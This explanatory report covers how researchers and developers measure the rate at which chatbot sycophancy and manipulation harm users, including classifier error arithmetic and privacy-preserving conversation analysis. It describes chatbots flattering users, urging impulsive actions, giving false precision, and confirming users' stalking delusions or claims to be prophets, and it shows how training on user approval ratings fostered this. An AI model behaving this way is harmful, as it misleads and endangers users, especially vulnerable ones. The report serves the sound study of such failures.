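# Measuring how often sycophancy and manipulation by AI chatbots harm users in real use

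## What is being counted, and why test results do not answer the question

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, for example through guilt, false urgency or deception. Researchers have documented both in the language models behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, mostly by sending the models prepared prompts and grading the replies. These tests don't measure how many people are harmed in ordinary use, which is much harder to find out. That number depends on how often a model fails, how many people use it, which can be hundreds of millions, and how often a failure leads to harm.

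### Flattery and steering

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives an everyday example of sycophancy. A user asks whether they were at fault for leaving rubbish in a park, and the chatbot validates the act so that the user can keep a good opinion of themselves. It would be manipulation if a shop's chatbot, set up to sell extended warranties, falsely told a hesitant customer that the offer ends in ten minutes.

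The shop's assistant is trying to steer the customer toward a particular decision. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour, defines manipulation as covertly pushing a person's judgements or decisions toward goals that the manipulator set beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts it with rational persuasion, where honest arguments lead people to beliefs they authentically endorse. In the park case, the chatbot needs no goal, and the user leaves holding the same opinion a little more firmly. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that "sycophant" once implied calculated insincerity for personal gain. A language model can produce the same behaviour without scheming, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly and developers train on those ratings. This behaviour can still cause harm. Someone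 whose chatbot keeps agreeing that the neighbours are spying on him can lose friends over it, although nobody intended that.

The two categories overlap because flattery can serve a hidden goal; *CogManip* lists winning trust through "excessive catering" among its tactics. The boundaries of sycophancy itself are also unclear. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), most papers borrow a definition based on answers that match the user's beliefs at the expense of truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not require a factual error. It counts a response as sycophantic if affirming the user displaced independent judgement or a correction that was due, so warmth or empathy alone does not count. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates praise from agreement because a model can do either without the other.

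These choices change results, so a "sycophancy rate" is close to meaningless without its definition. Klem and Peters describe two benchmarks that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests mainly for explicit agreement with a user's factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests for replies that protect a user's self-image.

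### Five things that get counted

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should quit his job to open a café, and the chatbot calls his poor plan brilliant. This praise is **what the chatbot does**, and a transcript is enough to show it, whether a customer or a tester typed the question.

**Exposure** is the number of people who receive such replies. A hundred flattering answers could have gone to a hundred people or to one. Counting the people requires production traffic (the conversations real users have with the deployed product) and a way to tell users apart, both of which developers have.

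Now the man writes that he has not slept for four days and that the café will end world hunger. This is a **crisis signal**, which is anything in a conversation that suggests suicidal intent, psychosis, mania or unhealthy attachment. Software can search conversations for such signals, but a signal is neither a diagnosis nor proof that the chatbot did harm. The man may have been manic before he opened the app, and the chatbot may have answered him well. A count of crisis signals therefore reflects who uses a product at least as much as how the product behaves.

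To show that a chatbot changed a user's beliefs or conduct, researchers need a comparison group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, recorded people's views before and after a conversation with a model and compared them with a control group who read information cards instead. Transcripts offer weaker evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations, using "disempowerment potential" for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and "actualized disempowerment" for those with visible signs that this had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or voiced regret. Sharma and colleagues warn that a lack of visible signs proves little. For example, a user might resign from his job because of a conversation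 and never return to the chat to mention it.

**Lasting harm**, such as debt or a hospital stay a year after the conversation, shows up in medical records, court filings and follow-up surveys, but seldom in the chat. Even a complete record would not show whether the harm was attributable to the chatbot, meaning that it would not have happened if the chatbot had answered differently. Someone who goes into debt opening a bad café, for example, might have opened it without a chatbot's encouragement.

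The frequency of an early item in this sequence may not predict the frequency of a later one. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. They distinguish "process harm", the affront to a person's reasoning that any manipulation attempt involves, from "outcome harm", which requires that the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. They note that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A company could therefore correctly report a high rate of manipulation attempts while a regulator correctly reports a low rate of violations.

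### Messages, conversations, people

The rate also depends on whether messages or users are counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. The share of users is higher because a single flagged message is enough to count a user, while that user's many ordinary messages lower the share of messages.

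Sharma and colleagues counted conversations because privacy rules limited them to one transcript at a time. This works for a quarrel that a user raises with the chatbot once, but less well for a delusional spiral, where user and chatbot may build up a false belief over twenty separate chats, none of which looks severe when read alone.

The largest errors come from converting weekly figures into yearly ones. Suppose one in 1,000 active users shows some feature in any given week. If the same people show it every week, the yearly figure is also one in 1,000. If different people show it each week, and the user base otherwise stays the same, the yearly figure is 52 in 1,000. The weekly figure fits both cases. In epidemiology, it is called a prevalence, the share of users with the feature within a stated period. It does not measure incidence, the rate at which new cases appear. Someone who spends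 six months in a delusional spiral is counted in the weekly prevalence about 26 times but in the incidence only once.

Researchers can't read a million chats by hand, so they use a classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "sycophantic" to a conversation or message. Here it is usually a prompted language model. Its sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that it flags; the filter that Sharma and colleagues used as a first pass kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. Its specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, which can be low for rare events even when sensitivity and specificity are high. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

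### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company measuring the wrong thing is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April, finished the next day, and was rolling it back by 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of two post-mortems, explains that during training the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term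 feedback and calls the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gives a small number of live users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the winning candidate was called HH internally. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

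Some of the expert testers, who try each model by hand, thought the update felt slightly off. Accounts of exactly what they said differ. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, the company had a vague warning from people, good numbers, and no pre-release test for sycophancy to help it decide between them. It released the update because the trial users had liked it.

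Users complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI itself listed more serious behaviour than flattery, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. The March version it restored was a poor baseline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also referring to that version when he called the last couple of updates "too sycophant-y and annoying".

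The two post-mortems are detailed but cover little beyond the chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI said 500 million people used the chatbot each week. It did not publish the share of conversations in which the update flattered someone, or the number of users who changed their minds, made a rash decision or came to harm.

Unlike the offline evaluations, the A/B test observed real people, but its result was still misleading because it recorded what they liked. A satisfaction metric can rise because the problem is getting worse. Sharma and colleagues later found the same pattern in Claude's feedback data, where conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up ratings at above-baseline rates.

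### What a better test would still miss

OpenAI built sycophancy evaluations after concluding that it needed them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an offline sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a fall of 64%. In early trials on live traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These results agree fairly well, which suggests that a well-made test can track whether a product is improving. But for live traffic, OpenAI gave only the relative change, not how often sycophancy occurred. A 69% fall would leave about 3% of replies sycophantic if the starting rate was one in ten, but about 0.03% if it was one in a thousand.

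Offline test scores cannot fill that gap, because testers choose prompts that are likely to go wrong. OpenAI says that it selects its mental-health test cases adversarially and that error rates on them do not represent average production traffic. On one such set, an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable responses from 27% to 92%, which cut failures by 89%. OpenAI estimated that failures in the corresponding production conversations fell by 65%. Klem and Peters drew 1,000 of their prompts from Reddit posts whose posters the community had already judged to be in the wrong. This is a sensible way to test whether a model will tell users they are wrong, but it does not measure how often users bring a chatbot a dispute in which they are at fault.

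Real use has a different mix of topics than tests do. In the Claude data, software development made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The result of a test made up entirely of relationship troubles could match that 8% and still greatly overstate the rate for the product as a whole.

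Test results also depend on the prompt and on how researchers reach the model. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the sycophancy samples under a baseline prompt and 3.1% under a "factual" one. Most researchers reach models through an API, the channel meant for programmers, rather than the app that the public uses. In a review cited by Klem and Peters, 96% of the 113 studies did so. When Klem and Peters compared the two channels, the consumer apps were generally more sycophantic. DeepSeek's model was an exception, siding with both parties to the same moral conflict in 43% of cases in the app and 82.3% through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found GPT-4o nearly twice as prone to negative behaviours through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction.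 It also found that the behaviour of one API endpoint reversed within two months. Because the gap between the channels varies by model and can change over time, no fixed correction factor can convert API results into app results.

Harm also depends on how users respond. Kirgis and colleagues had a second language model play the user for 20 turns, which is more than most tests attempt, but a simulated user cannot act on the conversation in real life, for example by resigning from a job. A real user may dismiss the flattery and leave, or may seek more of it. In Claude conversations that risked distorting a user's picture of reality, Sharma and colleagues most often found users actively seeking validation and building on it, and most of the patterns they identified escalated as the conversation went on. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that manipulation succeeds only if it changes a person's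 view, so a benchmark without human participants cannot record a success. Hard prompts push a test score above the everyday rate, while a test that stops after one reply misses anything that would have built up by the fiftieth, and the score alone does not show which error is larger.

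## How software turns private conversations into a rate

The evidence on how often a chatbot flatters people in ordinary use is in millions of private conversations stored on its developer's servers. Their volume is one reason to have a language model read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) adds that users confide sensitive matters and that some of the material would distress human reviewers. Anthropic built the Clio system for this purpose and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Researchers using it see only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. It has the fullest public documentation of any such system.

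### From a conversation to a cluster

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations from the free and paid consumer versions of Claude. Anthropic can pick conversations at random, which gives short and long ones the same chance of selection. Or it can pick Claude's replies at random and include the conversation around each one, which favours long conversations because they contain more replies. The choice can change a rate a lot. If 1% of conversations are problematic and have 50 replies each, while the rest have five, picking conversations gives a rate of 1% and picking replies gives about 9%.

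A small, cheap version of Claude then reads each transcript and answers set questions about it, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. One facet is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The prompt limits the answer to two sentences, without names, places or other proper nouns. If a man in Leeds describes his marriage, his employer and his plan for a café, Claude might write only that the user asked for advice on leaving a job to start a business. Some facets, such as the number of messages, can be computed without a model.

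Next, Clio groups the summaries. A separate model turns each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts these lists into k groups. It places k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps k secret because people running coordinated abuse could use it to work out how small an operation must be to avoid forming its own group.

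A larger version of Claude receives 50 random summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. It also arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a few dozen broad categories.

Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations, and another model removes any remaining cluster descriptions that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy protections on 5,000 conversations. Their automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw chats, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. They estimated that a run costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

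Clio also did well in accuracy checks, at least on topics. It reconstructed the mix of topics in 19,476 synthetic chats with 94% accuracy, and with 84% accuracy in synthetic chats about harmful subjects. Human reviewers judged 96% of its summaries of 200 real conversations to be accurate. The errors came mainly from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. But judging whether Claude flattered the user is harder than identifying what a chat was about. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the 2024 paper did not validate facets that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, so nobody should cite its accuracy figures in support of them.

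### Cluster sizes and tallies

An analyst can use Clio to calculate a percentage from the size of a cluster or from the answers to a multiple-choice question. Anthropic strongly recommends against using cluster sizes to measure how often a behaviour occurs. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. If Claude describes the same behaviour differently from one summary to the next, k-means may split it between several clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

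The labels also tend to be alarming. The prompts used to name clusters slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps a safety team find problems but inflates a count. Ordinary agreement with a user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Claude's answers also tend to confirm whatever the question presupposes. A researcher who asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, and provides no way to answer "nothing", will get a fault for every conversation.

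Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring prevalence, and it used them in its own study of emotional use. *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) prints the prompts. Classifiers picked out types such as counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay from about 4.5 million sampled conversations. Another prompt was a yes-or-no question about whether Claude pushed back against or refused anything the user requested or said, which is close to asking whether it avoided sycophancy. OpenAI also used a fixed category to estimate possible psychosis or mania, but its estimates include a per-user figure, which a sample of separate conversations can't provide.

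Three people labelled 100 conversations to check the classifiers. Their labels matched Claude's 84.3% of the time for the type of conversation and 89.8% of the time for pushback. That is decent agreement for behaviour that appears in a large share of chats, but an agreement rate is almost useless for judging how well a classifier detects rare behaviour. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious failure, a program that labels every conversation "no failure" will agree with the human raters 99.9% of the time without finding any of the failures.

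### Detectors that see only the reply

If software could recognise sycophancy from the chatbot's reply alone, an outside auditor could detect it without anyone processing what the user wrote. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for one narrow kind of sycophancy, where a model reverses its opinion because the user prefers the opposite.

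Researchers tested 17 models on 600 everyday topics, such as cleaning up after pets. They asked each model 30 times whether the topic was good or bad, and kept the topic for that model only if at least 80% of the answers agreed. Then, in a new conversation, they stated a preference for the other side without arguing for it and asked the same question another 30 times. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it took the side they had stated. This produced 290,460 labelled replies. Gemini 3 Flash reversed itself in 5.3% of its replies and Mistral-7B, a small open model, in 55.7%. More capable models generally reversed less often. The pooled rate also varied widely by subject, from 39% for education to 32% for relationships and 13% for health.

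None of these figures is a rate for real use, because every user in the experiment disagreed with the model and every reply had to open with a verdict. In real traffic, many users state no preference, or one the model already shares.

The detectors did poorly. Jiang and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one. Guessing scores 50%. The best detector trained on labelled examples averaged 70.1%. Two small language models that received only a prompt averaged 59.0% and 53.6%, though larger ones might do better. Detectors also did worse on model families they had not trained on. One design averaged 66.7% on the family it had trained on and 59.5% on others. Training on nine open models raised the score on OpenAI's models to 79.5%. On replies from one recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, the detectors in the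 main comparison were close to guessing.

The task was hard partly by design, because Jiang and colleagues told the models not to mention the user's preference, which removed giveaways such as "I like your choice". More fundamentally, they define sycophancy by comparison with what the model would otherwise have answered, and the reply doesn't contain that other answer. "Opening a café is a good idea" reads the same whether the model would have said it anyway or said it only because the user favoured the idea. A full transcript helps, since it shows what the user wanted to hear, but it lacks the other answer too. A developer could generate that answer by asking the model the user's question again without the user's opinion, as Jiang and colleagues did with their test prompts.

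The best detector's average accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. If it were equally accurate on sycophantic and ordinary replies, and 1% of a product's replies were sycophantic, it would flag about 35% of all replies. Fewer than one in fifty of those flags would be correct.

### What privacy costs

Clio analyzes conversations one at a time, and random sampling makes this more limiting because it picks up few conversations from the same user. In Anthropic's study of emotional use, the sample averaged no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any category. A delusional spiral spread over twenty chats would most likely appear in such a sample as a single chat, if at all.

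Researchers also cannot go back later to see what happened to users. The sample for the main usage study in the Clio paper covers eight days, and the sample for the study of emotional use covers thirteen. Each new study draws a separate sample from its own period, and Anthropic does not yet support studies that follow the same users over time. Tamkin and colleagues also list limits on data retention among their safeguards. Once a company has deleted a conversation, nobody can compare it with what the user did a year later.

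The minimum cluster sizes remove rare events. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic also applies the minimums to combinations of categories, so a researcher who wanted the rate of severe failures among Portuguese conversations about divorce might get no number.

These limits are mostly a matter of policy. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the size minimums and can trace results to individual accounts, which a small number of authorised staff may then review. The company could probably follow troubled users over several months if it chose to, though users might not want it to.

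Checks by outsiders have only just begun. In 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each design a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups chose their own questions and may publish results that embarrass the company. But they received only categories and percentages, so they could not check whether a conversation labelled "frustrated user" really involved one. They tested their questions beforehand on WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had caused misleading descriptions. It acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the chats.

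Giving outsiders more access also makes users' privacy harder to protect. At Anthropic's request, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users in the data from the three studies and failed. The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and in response Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats and showed that it can leak private details despite its protections. Larger minimums reduce the risk of identifying someone, but they also hide more of the rare cases that researchers studying harm are looking for.

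### The arithmetic of rare events

Even a classifier that can read every conversation has trouble with rare events. Suppose a chatbot seriously misleads the user in 1,000 of a million conversations, so the true prevalence, p, is 0.1%. The classifier has a sensitivity, Se, of 90%, so it catches 900 of the 1,000. Its specificity, Sp, is 99.9%, so it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other 999,000 conversations, which makes 999 false alarms. It therefore flags 1,899 conversations, or 0.19%. Only 47% of those flags are correct, and a company that published the flagged share as the prevalence would report nearly twice the true rate.

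In general, the flagged share q is:

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term counts the true cases that the classifier catches, and the second counts the false alarms. Anyone who knows Se and Sp can turn the equation round and recover the prevalence:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper, and people who use language models as judges have recently started using it. The numerator removes false alarms from the flagged share, and the denominator scales up the result to account for missed cases. In the example, this gives 0.000899 / 0.899, or 0.1%, which is the correct rate.

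The catch is that nobody is told the specificity. Someone has to estimate it, and the answer depends on it to a ridiculous degree. Here is the same flagged share of 0.19%, corrected with the same sensitivity of 90% but different beliefs about specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence | Cases per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.211% | 2,110 |
| 99.95% | 0.156% | 1,555 |
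| 99.9% | 0.100% | 1,000 |
| 99.85% | 0.044% | 444 |
| 99.8% | −0.011% | −112 |

Lowering the classifier's assumed specificity from 99.9% to 99.8% changes the corrected estimate from a thousand harmed conversations to a negative number. At 99.8%, the classifier would raise about 2,000 false alarms, more than the 1,899 flags the company observed. Errors in the assumed sensitivity change the estimate much less. If the company assumed that the classifier caught 80% of cases instead of 90%, the corrected prevalence would rise only from 0.100% to about 0.113%.

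Negative estimates occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue, three of four corrected rates for one film dataset fell below zero because the estimate of specificity was based on three labelled items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) treats the correction as valid only where the flagged share is at least 1 − Sp, and otherwise sets the estimate to zero. This convention is reasonable as long as readers know that such a zero can mean the behaviour is too rare for the classifier to measure. Readers of a company's safety report could easily take it to mean that the behaviour doesn't happen.

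Specificity also shifts with what people talk about. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes in the safety classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect violations of its rules. The classifiers wrongly flagged clusters of requests for help with CVs, security-related programming, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. If a classifier makes mistakes like these, a surge of interest in the game will raise the share of conversations it flags, even if the amount of harmful use stays the same. The Rogan–Gladen correction would help only if someone measured specificity again on the new mix of conversations.

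Low sensitivity, by contrast, makes the measured rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an automated judge checking customer-facing agents in live use caught only about 20% of known failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a prevalence from that result. For a judge this weak, the study estimates that a flagged share of 10% could correspond to a true share of 29% to 56%, and it offers even this range only as an order of magnitude. A sycophancy classifier that recognises gushing praise but misses quiet agreement could likewise make sycophancy seem rarer than it is.

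### What human labels can fix

Measuring the specificity properly requires people to label a very large number of conversations when the event is rare. If human raters check 100 harmless conversations and the classifier has flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, thirty times the rate in the example. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, they would need to label about 100,000 harmless conversations.

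Reading the flagged conversations takes much less work than estimating specificity. If the raters can read 3,500 of the million conversations and choose them at random, they should expect to find three or four true cases. If they found three, they could conclude only that the million conversations contain between about 180 and 2,500 true cases.

Now suppose the raters read 500 of the 1,899 flagged conversations and 3,000 of the unflagged ones. About 237 of the 500 will be true cases, so they can estimate that the flagged group contains roughly 820 to 980 true cases. False alarms no longer matter, because the raters have identified and excluded them. To get a total, they weight each conversation they read by the number it represents, which is about four for a flagged conversation and about 333 for an unflagged one.

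The remaining uncertainty comes from that second weight. The 998,101 unflagged conversations include 100 missed cases, and a sample of 3,000 will probably contain none of them. But finding none in 3,000 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about one in 1,000, or nearly 1,000 further cases. If the raters do find one, it adds 333 to the estimate. The total therefore still ranges from about 820 to nearly 2,000. That is much narrower than the range of 180 to 2,500 for the same amount of reading, with most of the improvement at the lower end.

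The raters could lower the upper end of the estimate by running a second, looser classifier over the unflagged conversations to narrow down where the missed cases are. If it flagged 20,000 borderline conversations that included nearly all of the 100 missed cases, a sample of 3,000 from those would contain about 15. The raters would still have to read some of the conversations neither classifier flagged, in case both miss the same cases.

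Measuring the software's precision requires someone to read flagged conversations, which are the ones users would least like a stranger to see. For its study of emotional use, Anthropic labelled only conversations that users had opted in to sharing, for instance by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. This respects privacy, but people who send feedback may differ from people who don't, so a precision measured on the first group may be wrong for the second.

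Recent work on language-model judges mostly deals with how to report the remaining uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines the Rogan–Gladen correction with a confidence interval and gives an adaptive method for allocating human labels to shorten the interval. When the event is rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so most of those labels should go to conversations without the problem. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two conditions. Correction reduced this to 3.2 points, and with only 48 labelled examples per condition, the interval included zero.

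*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares the correction with an alternative called prediction-powered inference, in which the estimate comes from human labels and the classifier only adjusts it. Suppose people label 1,000 random conversations and find sycophancy in 12%. The classifier flags 15% of those same conversations and 17% of the full million, which suggests that the sample contains slightly less sycophancy than the full set. The method then raises the 12% by some or all of the two-point gap, using the fraction that makes the estimate most stable. It doesn't divide by Se + Sp − 1, so it avoids the extreme estimates that the Rogan–Gladen formula produces when that number is small. It works well for common behaviour, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, a random 1,000 conversations contain about one true case, so the human labels provide very little information unless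 the sample is weighted towards flagged conversations.

Human labels also go out of date. A developer can reuse its estimates of sensitivity and specificity on the next model only if the classifier makes the same errors on both, and the detectors that Jiang and colleagues tested often did worse on unseen models. Comparing the flagged share between versions is misleading even when the classifier's error rates stay the same. If an update to the chatbot in the worked example eliminated the problem, the classifier would still wrongly flag about 1,000 conversations per million, and the flagged share would fall by only 47%. The share could fall just as much if the new model still flattered people but in a style the classifier didn't recognise.

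## How often Claude and other assistants flatter or mislead in everyday use

The disempowerment study by Sharma and colleagues was the first large-scale search for this kind of harm in real conversations with a chatbot. It covers 1,499,397 conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, about 62% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The study defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If Claude leads them to think the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there, that is reality distortion. If it nudges them into ranking economic needs above nature when they care more about nature, that is value judgement distortion. If it drafts a public comment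 that misstates their position and they submit it, that is action distortion.

A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly rates the potential for each distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for reality distortion is mild if a user asks whether 5G towers cause COVID and Claude answers that there has been a lot of debate. It is moderate if a user thinks a neighbour is spying on them through a clicking television and Claude agrees that this is absolutely possible. In one severe example, a user wants to invest their life savings in Bitcoin according to the phases of the moon, and Claude congratulates them on their accuracy.

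The study also rates four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as during an acute crisis.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were clearly technical or factual and those where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the total. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated each of these on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened.

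### One conversation in 1,300

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Anthropic published approximate rates for the other categories in its own summary of the study:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
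| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The rate varies greatly by topic. The paper found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of relationship and lifestyle conversations and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, though the relationships figure is nearer 9.5% in the chart in Anthropic's summary. The large share of software conversations lowers the overall rate. Such potential also tended to be more common where users were more vulnerable, attached or dependent.

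Sharma and colleagues grouped the roughly 7,200 Claude conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential into 132 clusters and had Opus 4.5 identify the mechanism in each. The most common was sycophantic validation, where Claude agrees too readily. The second was false precision, where Claude gives exact answers to questions nobody can answer, such as when an ex-partner will get in touch. Outright fabrication was rare. In one severe cluster, users said that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them, and Claude treated technical glitches and chance timing as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, Claude agreed with users who claimed to be prophets or God.

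This finding partly results from the method. The instructions to Opus 4.5 list sycophancy as a sign of mild reality distortion and sustained sycophancy as a sign of moderate distortion, and they exclude ordinary task failures such as wrong calculations. With these instructions, Opus was bound to find a lot of validation. However, they also list fabricated information as a sign of severe distortion, so Opus could have found more fabrication than it did.

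The other two distortions, of value judgements and of actions, usually stayed at a steady level during a conversation, while reality distortion tended to escalate. With value judgements, Claude mostly judged people the user knew, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side. With actions, it mostly wrote complete scripts. Some users asked 50 to 100 times in one conversation for the next message to send to a love interest, and Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying.

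Such heavy delegation doesn't seem typical of Claude's users. Anthropic reports that a Stanford group, which ran its own study of Claude traffic in 2026, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations. They usually adapted Claude's output before using it.

### What fifty conversations can validate

To check Claude Opus 4.5's ratings, one person scored 50 conversations on the seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. The model's rating matched the person's exactly 74.29% of the time and was within one level 96.29% of the time. Sharma and colleagues call this high agreement, and it may be good enough for sorting conversations into broad groups, but we can learn very little from it about whether severe cases really occur in one conversation in 1,300.

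Coming within one level is easy on a four-point scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A program that rated every conversation "moderate" would miss only those the human rated "none". The measure also counts a "severe" rating from Claude as a success when the human rated the conversation "moderate", though this mistake would inflate the severe rate.

That mistake matters because moderate cases are much more common. The study found about 6,100 conversations with moderate reality distortion potential and 1,140 with severe. Suppose those counts were correct, and Claude then misrated a tenth of the moderate conversations as severe and a tenth of the severe ones as moderate. About 610 conversations would enter the severe group and 114 would leave it, so the severe count would rise by over 40% even though the error rate was the same in both directions.

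Opus 4.5 could also label a harmless conversation severe. It read 110,233 conversations, so if it wrongly rated 1% of them severe for reality distortion, it would raise about 1,100 false alarms, nearly the entire severe total. At 0.5%, about half of the total would be false. The false-alarm rate can't be much above 1%, or Opus 4.5 would have rated more conversations severe than it did. The check on 50 conversations can't narrow the rate further, because even if Opus 4.5 had made no such error in any of them, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The researchers also picked extra conversations that looked severe, which left fewer of the 50 to test for false alarms.

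There is direct evidence that at least one of the seven scales flags conversations it shouldn't. Authority projection is the only scale with more severe cases than moderate ones, which is odd for a scale of increasing severity. In the flagged conversations, the most common pattern was users treating Claude as a mentor or adviser. The second most common was users making Claude play a servant and call them "Master", which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

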